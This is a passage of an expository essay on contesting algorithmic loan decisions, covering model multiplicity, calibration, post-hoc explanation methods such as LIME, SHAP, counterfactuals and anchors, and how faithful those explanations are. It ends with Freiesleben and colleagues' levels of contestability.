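Here that is min(7/20, 13/20), or 0.35.

The proof assumes that her recorded features are correct and that the deployed model is itself a random draw. The second assumption fails if lender A has a good reason to think its model is better than the others. The proof also requires that nobody choose the comparison models with her in mind. The 44% from the COMPAS data therefore can't be used here, because Marx and colleagues searched, person by person, for an accurate model that would contradict the deployed one. Such a search can show that a contradicting model exists, but not how common such models are.

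Twenty models also give only a rough estimate. With 7 acceptances out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance share runs from about 0.15 to 0.59. The estimate of the smaller share, whether acceptances or rejections, tends to be too low. If the procedure were evenly split, the true smaller share would be 0.50, but the average estimate from 20 models would be only about 0.41, because any split other than ten to ten gives a smaller share below 0.50.

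The theorem gives at least a 35% chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about the applicant. It doesn't give the chance that her rejection is wrong, because one particular model has already made that decision. The models could split 13 to 7 in favor of rejection whether rejecting her is correct or not. Suppose 48 in every 100 people with her features repay. At a threshold of 0.50, the correct decision is to reject her. The 7 accepting models are wrong, which meets the theorem's 35% minimum, but lender A deployed one of the other 13, so her rejection is correct. If 52 in every 100 repay instead, her rejection is wrong, and so are all 13 rejecting models.

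Calculating the chance that this rejection is wrong also requires knowing how often the majority of models is right about people in her position. The chance could be well below 0.35 if the majority is usually right, or far higher if the models tend to make the same mistake about such people. The split does show that lender A's procedure is unreliable for her. In Huang and Grote's terms, that seems enough to trigger a review, but not to overturn the decision.

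A reviewer would learn more from the 20 scores than from the votes. If the scores lie between 0.47 and 0.53, all the models rate her as a borderline case, and Freiesleben and colleagues attribute this kind of conflict to uncertainty in the outcome itself. If they run from 0.20 to 0.80, the models have learned very different things about people like her, and more data on such people might resolve the disagreement.

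### When two different scores are both sound

So far all the models have used the same features. Suppose instead that lender A's model uses only income and lender B's uses only time in the current job. Suppose also that 46% of people with our applicant's income repay, and 58% of people with her time in the job do. Both models are calibrated, meaning their scores match the share of people who repay, so A's model gives her 0.46 and B's gives her 0.58. Both are sound estimates because she belongs to both groups.

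The two numbers also don't determine what score a lender with both features would give her. If 20 people belong to both groups, 14 of them might repay, or only 8. Both are compatible with the totals of 46 and 58, so her score could become 0.70 or 0.40.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of it, that one person or event belongs to many classes, each of which may give a different probability. The paper argues that this is not really a problem, since one can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on whichever groups are of interest. That answer is reasonable for a forecaster but less helpful to a loan applicant, because the lender makes that choice.

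Freiesleben and colleagues define epistemic correctness relative to a set of features, so lender A's rejection and lender B's acceptance can both be epistemically correct. One lender has still misjudged the outcome, because the applicant either would repay or wouldn't, but that doesn't mean either lender estimated badly.

If two models use identical features, however, 0.46 and 0.58 can't both be right, because the share of people with exactly those features who repay is a single number. Both models can still be calibrated. For example, a lender that predicted the average repayment rate for everyone would be calibrated but wrong about nearly everyone's odds.

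*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how two parties with the same data can narrow such a disagreement. The parties first group the people to whom B's model gives clearly higher scores than A's. Suppose A's scores for this group average 0.46, B's average 0.58, and 56% of the group repaid. A's scores are too low by 0.10 on average, and adding 0.10 to each reduces the average squared error in the group by 0.10², or 0.01. The parties then look for another group on which the models differ. Every round makes at least one model measurably more accurate, so the process soon ends, with two models that agree about almost everyone.

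This procedure corrects scores without anybody knowing why the models differed, so it is a counterexample to the idea that correction requires an explanation first. However, it requires repayment data, which lenders don't have for the people they reject. The corrected model may also be a different type from the original. Roth and colleagues argue that multiplicity arises because developers restrict themselves to one type of model. The loan example illustrates this, since a rule that approved borrowers with exactly one of the two features would be right about all 100, but it isn't linear.

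Roth and colleagues also stress that their procedure guarantees that the models agree, not that they are right. For example, if it rains on half of all days, nobody can tell from the record of wet and dry days whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or half the days were certain to be wet. The models will also still disagree about a few people. For these cases, they suggest a panel of experts or using the more favourable score, which is feasible if there are few of them.

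Disagreement is better evidence of a mistake when one model is clearly more accurate. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a widely used American credit score with a machine learning model, using Experian data on a million households from 2004 to 2015. Both predict whether someone will default, meaning fall at least 90 days behind on a debt, within two years. Given one person who defaulted and one who didn't, the credit score ranked the defaulter as riskier about 85% of the time, and the new model did so about 91% of the time. The study concludes that the credit score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that didn't match their actual chance of default. That conclusion depends on the credit score being less accurate, so the same argument doesn't work against one of two equally accurate models.

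### Disclosing, averaging, abstaining and asking a human

The simplest response is to disclose the disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision makers to tell each person how much the models conflict in her case. Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to give decision makers a tool for computing conflict ratios, which could store a small number of alternative models. Our applicant would learn from the disclosure that she has some grounds for a complaint, but not what to argue. A low conflict ratio could also mislead her, since it may only mean that the lender compared too few models or models that were too alike.

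Averaging the models, or letting them vote, makes the decision depend less on chance. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, point out that small groups of models can still disagree with one another. If 35% of the models that lender A might train would accept our applicant, a majority vote among five of them would accept her about 24% of the time. With 101 models, she would be accepted about 0.1% of the time. But if 52 in 100 people like her repay, rejecting her is a mistake, and the larger vote makes that mistake almost certain. Averaging across lenders with different information can also produce the wrong decision. The mean of 0.46 and 0.58 is 0.52, which would get her the loan, even if a model using the combined features would have scored her at 0.40.

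A decision maker could also give people the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo tested a rule that assigns each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Compared with the average single model built without the search for equal error rates, the rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. It also had better balanced accuracy, which weights reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally, than averaging the models or picking one at random.

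Singh and Castillo compare this rule to a built-in appeal, since it grants what a successful objection would have won. They acknowledge that it succeeds partly because the training data contain too few non-reoffenders, as nobody can confirm that a recently released person has stayed out of prison for five years. This shortage biases the scores upwards, and leniency helps to offset that. A lender's data might not have the same bias. The rule also gets more lenient with every model added to the set.

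A system can also abstain, making no prediction when the models conflict. Lockfisch and colleagues required groups of two, five or ten networks to be unanimous, which generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable, but abstaining means fewer people get a decision. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* notes that if a system set aside everyone with a conflicting prediction, the abstention rate would equal the ambiguity. On the COMPAS data, that would be around half of all defendants. A lender could set aside only applicants with a high conflict ratio, but they would still have no loan if nobody then took up their cases.

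The right next step depends on the reason for abstaining. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that rules out both predictions. If lender A has seen six people like our applicant and three repaid, it knows little about her odds. If it has seen 6,000 and 3,000 repaid, it knows her odds well, but they support neither "will repay" nor "will default". More loans of the same kind would help in the first case, while the second requires new information about her.

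When equally accurate models disagree about a person, that is a good reason to send the case to a human, provided the human doesn't just follow the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether admissions officers do, using 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models put over 70% of the applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. But the officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no cutoff. The paper cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores did lead to longer sentences. The admissions experiment wasn't designed to show whether the officers' decisions were right.

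Disclosure, averaging, abstention and the lowest-risk rule only require running several models and comparing the results, so a lender can adopt any of them without knowing why the models differ. A human reviewer can often do without knowing this too, if a new fact such as a signed job contract settles the case. But a reviewer who has to decide which models to rely on for our applicant needs to know why they disagree. If the cause is random seeds, there may be no reason to prefer either group. If the 13 rejecting models penalize late-night applications and the other 7 don't, the reviewer can ask whether that penalty makes sense for someone who works nights. If all 20 had learned the penalty from the same old loans, they might all reject her. Her conflict ratio would then be zero, and the vote would give no one a reason to review her case.

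## How are a finished model's decisions explained, and are the explanations faithful?

Reviewers can check whether lender A's model penalizes late-night applications without reading its formula. They run the model on the applicant's record, change the hour, and run it again. Many post-hoc explanation methods, which explain a model after training, automate a version of this test by trying many changes and condensing the results into a few numbers or a sentence. Such an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. The decision can still be wrong, for example because the model used a false income figure.

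It is easiest to see what the methods do on a model that one can check by hand. Suppose lender A's model is

score = 0.40 + 0.005 × income − 0.02 × card balance − 0.08 × night,

with income and card balance in thousands of dollars, and "night" equal to 1 for late-night applications and 0 for all others. Our applicant earns $40,000, owes $3,000 on her card and applied at night, so her score is 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.06 − 0.08 = 0.46. Nobody needs a separate explanation of a formula this short, but it gives us something to check the explanations against.

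### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method works on any classifier because it needs only the model's outputs.

LIME starts from one case and makes many altered copies of it. For example, it removes random words from a text, or it can vary the income, card balance and hour in a loan application. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If f is the model, g the formula and π(z) the weight of copy z, LIME chooses the g that minimizes the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² while using no more than a set number of features. The output is a short list of features and their weights in the formula.

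Lender A's toy model is already linear, so LIME would recover its weights. Real models are usually non-linear, so LIME's formula can be expected to hold only near the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even in that region, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggest measuring how closely the formula matches the model on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

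### Shapley values: dividing up a score

Shapley values divide the gap between one person's score and the average score among the model's inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used method.

The calculation starts from the average score, with nothing known about the applicant. It then reveals her features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. Since the changes can depend on the order, it goes through every possible order and takes the average. The Shapley value of feature i is

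φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, v(S) is the expected score when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so in practice software often samples some of them.

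For a linear model with independent features, all this reduces to each feature's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose lender A's applicants earn $50,000 and owe $2,000 on average, and a quarter of them apply at night. The average score is then 0.59, and our applicant's Shapley values are:

- income: 0.005 × (40 − 50) = −0.05
- card balance: −0.02 × (3 − 2) = −0.02
- night: −0.08 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.06

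These add up to −0.13, the gap between 0.59 and 0.46. Relative to the average applicant, the hour lowered her score more than her income did.

Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain a score as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and the value assigned to a feature does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

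These properties don't guarantee that a feature's Shapley value is the amount an applicant would gain by changing that feature. Suppose lender A subtracted 0.08 only if someone applied at night and also had card debt. Compared with a person to whom neither applies, our applicant would get Shapley values of −0.04 each for the hour and the debt. But changing either one would restore the full 0.08.

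### Counterfactual search: the smallest change that matters

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by searching for an altered record x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the applicant's real record, y′ is the score she needs, and d measures the distance between her real record and the altered one. The first term penalizes missing the target score, and the second penalizes large changes. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the altered record scores close enough to the target.

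For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of applicants' values from the median value, so a change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Measuring d this way also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

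Suppose our applicant's target is 0.51, just over the threshold. She could reach it with an income of $50,000 or a card balance of $500. If the median absolute deviation is $10,000 for income and $1,000 for card balances, these changes have distances of 1 and 2.5. The search picks the change with the smaller distance, and lender A tells her that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $50,000. If card balances varied more, with a deviation of $5,000, the second distance would be 0.5, and the lender would tell her about her card balance instead.

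She could also have applied during the day, which would have given her a score of 0.54. But three-quarters of applicants apply during the day, so the median absolute deviation of "night" is zero, and the distance formula would have to divide by zero. Somebody at lender A has to decide how much distance a switch from night to day adds, and that decision may determine whether she learns about the night rule.

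Wachter and colleagues call their distance a first choice that users should refine for the task. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and warn that a counterfactual may leave out factors that mattered. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, then race affected that person's treatment, but race may have mattered even if the counterfactual doesn't change it. Similarly, "you would have got the loan with an income of $50,000" is true of our applicant but is no evidence that the hour was irrelevant.

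### Anchors: a rule that nearly settles the outcome

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, later worried that people couldn't tell how far its explanations applied. In *Anchors* (2018), they proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule. The rule counts as an anchor if it applies to the person and the prediction stays the same at least 95% of the time when the method varies only the features outside the rule. One of their models, trained on data from the Lending Club website, predicted "bad loan" for a borrower, and the anchor was a credit score of 649 or less.

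The search starts with an empty rule and tests each condition that could be added. It uses samples to estimate which condition best keeps the prediction unchanged, adds that one, and repeats until the rule reaches 95% with high confidence. Shorter rules are preferable because they usually cover more people.

An anchor for our applicant might be "earns $40,000 or less and applied at night". Anyone who meets both conditions and owes at least $1,000 scores 0.50 or below, so lender A rejects them. The rule is therefore an anchor if at least 95% of the sampled people owe that much. If the samples come from a population with little card debt, the rule may need a third condition.

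"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" reports a user study in which if-then rules, called anchors, helped people predict a model's behaviour more accurately and with less effort than linear explanations did. It also notes that anchors may be longer for people near the threshold, who often have the most reason to complain.

### How much the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

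Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between attribution methods by applying six of them to eight models and four datasets. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. The other four were gradient methods, which start from how much the score would change if a feature changed slightly.

One of the models was a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data on American defendants. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six explanation methods, the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, possibly because each applicant had 20 features, which allow more different rankings. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two of the gradient methods was 0.001.

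In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two methods can also agree on which features matter but not on how much. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares the features that SHAP and LIME rank highest across a whole credit-risk model. The two top-ten lists share eight features, but the study finds no statistically significant agreement in how they order those eight. LIME's top feature, owning a home, is eleventh under SHAP.

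Some disagreement between explanations is random because LIME and KernelSHAP rely on samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that running either one twice on the same input gives different numbers. But this can't account for much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, since they ran the sampling methods either until the results settled or with far more samples than earlier work recommended.

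Switching to another model adds disagreement between explanations, even if the prediction stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for a case, across 20 datasets, and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features.

### Why correct methods give different answers

Attributions can conflict even when none of the methods has failed. The table gives four correct attributions for our applicant. The first two come from gradient methods, with the first being the slope of the score and the second that slope times her own value. The other two are Shapley values with different comparison groups, or baselines.

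| Feature | Slope | Slope × her value | Shapley value, against all applicants | Shapley value, against night applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +0.005 | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Card balance (thousands) | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Night | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0 |

Her income is the least important feature in the first column and the most important in the second. It helps her in the second column and hurts her in the third, because $40,000 is more than zero but less than the average income. The slopes also depend on the units. If lender A recorded income in tens of thousands of dollars, the slope would be 0.05 instead of 0.005, and income would rank above the card balance.

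In the last column, we assume that night applicants earn $42,000 and owe $4,000 on average. Applying at night doesn't lower our applicant's score relative to theirs, because they all applied at night too. A lender that explained her score by comparing her with "similar applicants" could therefore leave out the night rule without stating anything false.

LIME's results depend on how widely it samples. Suppose the score rises with income up to $42,000 and falls twice as fast above that. If LIME samples incomes within $2,000 of our applicant's $40,000, it finds that extra income helps. If it samples evenly from $20,000 to $60,000 and weights all the samples equally, it finds that extra income hurts. Wachter and colleagues similarly found that local approximations can give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance, even with only one feature.

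Correlated features cause another problem. Suppose lender A also records who works night shifts, exactly those people apply at night, and neither feature is related to income or debt. The formula never uses the work schedule. If v(S) is the average score of people who share the known features, learning that our applicant works nights lowers her expected score as much as learning that she applied at night, so each feature gets −0.03. If we instead hold the known features fixed and draw the rest from all applicants, ignoring the correlation, the hour gets the whole −0.06 and the work schedule gets nothing.

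Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call these the conditional and the interventional versions, and explain that they agree only if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but suggest assuming independence to simplify the calculation, which leads to the interventional version. The conditional version can attribute part of a decision to a feature that the model ignores, while the interventional version runs the model on people who may not exist, such as day workers who apply at night.

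Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They want researchers to report the baseline, the sampling distribution and other choices along with the numbers. This is good advice, but someone with a more precise question can often rule out some of the choices. If our applicant wants to know whether the model itself uses her work schedule, the conditional version is the wrong one to use. If she wants to know how much applying at night hurt her chances, the comparison has to include daytime applicants.

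### Choosing which truth to tell

A lender can exploit these choices by looking through many true explanations and giving the applicant one that suits its own purposes. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. If lender A would rather not discuss the night rule, it can cite her income instead. She may then spend a year trying to earn more, when the same application would have succeeded at noon.

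Even a well-intentioned lender has power over what an explanation includes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that an explanation has to be partial to be useful, so somebody has to choose its contents. Without standards or a way for the person affected to state her preferences, the decision maker makes that choice alone.

Requiring lenders to state their criterion for selecting counterfactual explanations may not help much. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which the counterfactual that changes the fewest features involves a person's gender. A provider that wants to keep gender out of the explanation can look at all the candidates first, then announce a different but reasonable criterion, such as the shortest straight-line distance, that selects another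 candidate. An auditor who sees only the announced criterion would find nothing wrong.

Someone can also change the attributions that an explanation method produces while leaving the model's predictions almost the same. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that most situations in which people ask for explanations are adversarial. The provider then has a motive to manipulate the explanation, and many ways to do so because post-hoc methods are so ambiguous. Contesting a decision is adversarial in this sense. The objection is much weaker when an engineer is debugging her own employer's model, because she has no reason to fool herself.

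### Are post-hoc explanations "fool's gold"?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, make a broader criticism that applies regardless of anyone's motives. They call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because the plausible reasons such explanations offer may not be the actual reasons for a decision.

They compare the methods to a judge's clerk. A prisoner denied parole asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that this was the reason. But the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, that would have fit the data just as well.

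Their other main example is an imaginary law school that admits students with a neural network, using only their college grades and scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The school explains the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection with a straight line that fits it well around an LSAT score of 165. According to the line, an applicant with a 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0. The network requires at least 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the line and earned a 3.0 would be rejected.

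A defender of LIME can reply that the school should have fitted a new line near the applicant with the 175. Babic and Cohen argue that if every applicant gets her own line, the line that explains one person's rejection may imply that the school should have admitted someone else it rejected. To them, this shows that the school isn't applying the rules it gives as explanations, and that the explanations are insincere.

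Babic and Cohen also consider a defence by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who thinks people need a justification. On her view, a bank can offer any legitimate reason consistent with the data, even if it isn't the one that produced the decision. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the actual reason. I don't explain a rejection by naming an acceptable ground on which I could have rejected you. That seems right for our applicant in particular. "Your income is too low" is a legitimate reason for a lender to give, but it would keep her from challenging the night rule.

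The clerk analogy is less convincing because the clerk only looks at past decisions, while LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search run the model on new cases. A clerk who could do the same could have the judge decide the case again with a diploma added, then with a different T-shirt, and see which one mattered. The analogy does fit the conditional version of SHAP, which can attribute half of a penalty to our applicant's work schedule even though the penalty depends only on the hour.

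The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the mathematical version of the objection. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* and Babic and Cohen both report her argument that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. This is true of a simple model meant to replace the complex one everywhere, but not of a statement about part of the model's behaviour. "With an income of $50,000 and everything else unchanged, this model would have given you 0.51" is true of lender A's model, and anyone with access can check it by running the model once. It leaves a lot out, but that doesn't make it false. The different lines for different law school applicants can also all be accurate, like the slopes of a road at different points, provided the school doesn't present any of them as its admission rule.

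Post-hoc methods have also revealed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and labeled 94% of the test posts correctly. The explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The problem was not visible from the accuracy figure. Even rough attributions are enough for this purpose, because they only need to prompt an engineer to check the data.

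To explain an individual decision, one can run several methods and trust only what they agree on. *XALIGN* (2026) does this with credit data, treating agreement as evidence about the model and disagreement as a warning. Its three methods consistently found that the loan's duration and amount were influential, but two found clear effects of age where the third found almost none for most groups. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME and KernelSHAP fit the same kind of formula and differ mainly in how they weight the samples, so they may well make the same mistakes. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns against averaging methods that disagree, because the average of two conflicting rankings "is not the consensus of anything".

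Counterfactuals are the best of these methods overall. They take little computation, and Huang and Grote add that they are intuitive, since children learn counterfactual reasoning between the ages of about five and twelve. Their weakness is that a lender can choose which true counterfactual to give. Attributions are less selective because they cover every feature, but they are much easier to misread. Even a faithful explanation of either kind may not be enough to overturn a decision because, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, it can only reveal that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case.

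### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. People can understand an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms, directly. The toy version of lender A's model is interpretable. Anyone who reads it can see the 0.08 penalty for applying at night, and the lender can't hide the penalty by choosing a clever baseline. The applicant still wouldn't know why the penalty was there, but she would know to ask about it.

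Babic and Cohen also prefer interpretable models where they are suitable, but warn that these may be less accurate. In their law school example, a linear model gets 9 of 150 students wrong and the neural network gets 6 wrong. A difference of three students is too small to show much. The data are also invented, with the admissible and inadmissible students drawn from two normal distributions. If the two groups were equally spread out, the best possible boundary would be a straight line, and the network's advantage would be luck.

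Real-world comparisons can also be hard to interpret. The machine learning model in the study of Experian data beat a conventional credit score, but the gap doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model, because the conventional score's formula is secret too.

How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model probably depends on the type of data. In their paper on anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues write that almost no interpretable rule-based system is suitable for text or images, because they have too many features. A loan file with 20 named entries is a much easier case. Interpretable models can also be nonlinear. In the earlier example with four groups of borrowers, the rule "approve anyone with exactly one of the two kinds of credit" beat every linear classifier, and it is simple enough to print on a leaflet. Many different models often fit the same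 data about equally well, so a lender can't show that accuracy requires a black box without checking whether one of them is simple.

Using an interpretable model doesn't prevent every dispute about explanations. Krishna and colleagues found that attribution methods disagreed even about logistic regression, a relatively simple model, though the disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks. But if the model is a short formula, the parties can settle such a dispute by reading it.

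### When a language model writes the reasons

A lender might also use a language model to write its rejection letters. If the language model only turns a list of attributions into sentences, a reviewer can check the letter against the list. The letter could still be unfaithful, because it may misstate the list or the list itself may misdescribe the classifier.

The problem is harder if the language model read the application and recommended the rejection itself. When asked for its reasons, it generates more text, and the reasons it gives may not match whatever produced the recommendation. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's low income is therefore poor evidence that her income made the difference. A reviewer can use the same kind of test that works on lender A's classifier, changing only the hour on the application and asking for a new recommendation several times, since the answers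 may vary at random. If the model usually recommends approving the daytime version, the hour mattered, and a letter that mentions only her income leaves out a reason for the rejection.

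## What information would justify overturning a decision?

Suppose lender A faithfully explains to our applicant that applying at night lowered her score by 0.08. She now knows something about the model, but not whether anybody made a mistake. To judge that, she has to notice that the rule looks wrong. Selbst and Barocas think most criticism of models works this way, with intuition as the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a model and judging it.

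Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death, which anyone who knows about asthma would question. The pattern was real in the hospital records because patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to the hospital sooner and got faster treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might have turned away people who needed that treatment.

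Intuition is less useful when a pattern is merely strange. If the same model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer, a doctor would have struggled to say whether that was a mistake. People often use machine learning to find patterns nobody would have guessed, so surprise is weak evidence of an error. People are also good at inventing explanations for false patterns.

A correct intuition may not help the person who complains. A doctor who spots the asthma pattern knows that the model misjudges some patients, but a particular patient may not have asthma. Freiesleben and colleagues try to work out how much a conflict between an explanation and an intuition proves about one person.

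### Four levels of error

They write the normatively correct decision as y, which is 1 if our applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. The epistemically correct decision is to accept her only if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the repayment rate among people with her true features x and τ is the threshold. Lender A has only a model's estimate of the repayment rate, p̂, and a record of her features, x̃, so it accepts her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

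The actual decision can therefore depart from the epistemically correct one because the estimate is off, because the record is off, or both.

Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What it means for our applicant | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Facts the model never saw |
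| Epistemic contestability | More than half of the people with her true features repay | A corrected record, or conflict among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar | A counterfactual or anchor that clashes with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives somebody similar a wrong score | A LIME result that clashes with a correct intuition |

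If her record is accurate, each of the lower three levels implies the one below it, but not the reverse. A wrong decision about her is also a wrong decision in her neighbourhood, since she is in it, and a wrong decision requires a wrong score. Normative contestability isn't part of this chain, because lender A could misjudge the odds for people like her and still be right that she would default. Freiesleben and colleagues put it at the top because the lender's aim is to lend to people who will repay.

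### Why explanations find errors only nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues pair three explanation methods with three rules of thumb to test what explanations can prove. Counterfactuals can conflict with the expectation that very similar people should get the same decision. LIME can conflict with the expectation that, say, a higher income never makes someone a worse risk. Anchors can conflict with the belief that some fact about a person is reason enough to approve or reject them.

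A decision tree trained on the records of German loan applicants rejected someone who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If those two applications deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual alone doesn't show which.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, a lender places applicants on a scale from 0 to 1, where a person's place, x, equals their chance of repaying. The lender should accept everyone above 0.50. But its model scores people at 2x up to the midpoint and at 2 − 2x beyond it, and accepts scores above 0.50, so it accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75. A man at 0.20 scores 0.40, and the model rejects him. At 0.26 he would have scored 0.52 and got the loan. People at 0.20 and 0.26 deserve the same decision, so he has found a real mistake. However, the mistake is that the model accepts people at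 0.26, only 26 in 100 of whom repay, and his own rejection is correct.

LIME proves even less. In the same example, a woman at 0.60 on the scale has a score of 0.80, when it should be 0.60. LIME would show that moving up the scale lowers her score, when it should raise it. Yet the model correctly accepts her and everyone within 0.10 of her.

The LIME theorem also requires LIME's formula to fit well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance of the suspicious feature's term. If income has a weight of −0.01 per thousand dollars and the sampled incomes have a standard deviation of $2,000, that variance is (0.01 × 2)², or 0.0004. The sampled features must also vary independently, and all the samples must lie close to the applicant.

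Suppose everyone with large savings deserves a loan, and an anchor shows that the model rejects 95% of people who want a long loan. If more than 5% of the sampled people have large savings and want a long loan, the model must be rejecting someone who deserves a loan. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, this again shows only that there is an error nearby.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for people who meet the conditions of the rule of thumb, unlike the person in their counterexample for anchors. If the rule has no exceptions, an applicant who does have large savings was wrongly rejected, and she can show this without an anchor. But such rules are rare. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that heavy debts or an unstable work history can outweigh even a very high salary.

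The German applicant may also have a better argument than the theorem suggests. A larger loan is normally harder to repay, so the lender can defend refusing a loan of 1,344 only by admitting that its model is wrong to approve one of 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues accept similar reasoning when someone corrects a false entry. They let that person assume the model is right, because the lender could object only by doubting a model it relies on.

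However, a close counterfactual isn't always suspicious, because any threshold separates people who are nearly identical. Even a perfect model would reject someone with a probability of 0.499 and accept someone with a probability of 0.501. Some sharp lines are also deliberate, such as refusing loans to 17-year-olds and granting them to 18-year-olds. The German decision tree was also a poor model, which the researchers overfit on purpose. It classified 68% of applicants correctly in a dataset where 70% were good risks, so approving everybody would have been slightly more accurate. The example illustrates the logic, but it doesn't show how often real lenders' models behave like this.

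### Holding lenders to their own norms

In this framework, a person can object to a decision only on the decision maker's own terms. Freiesleben and colleagues' reason is practical. Most disputes never reach a court, and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument that starts from its own aim of lending to people who will repay.

This choice leaves out much of what people object to. If people who apply at night do repay less often, rejecting our applicant may be epistemically correct, and she has no complaint against the night rule itself. A rule that used her race could also pass if it predicted repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions can be discriminatory and that data may reflect past injustice, but they set these objections aside because other researchers have studied them at length.

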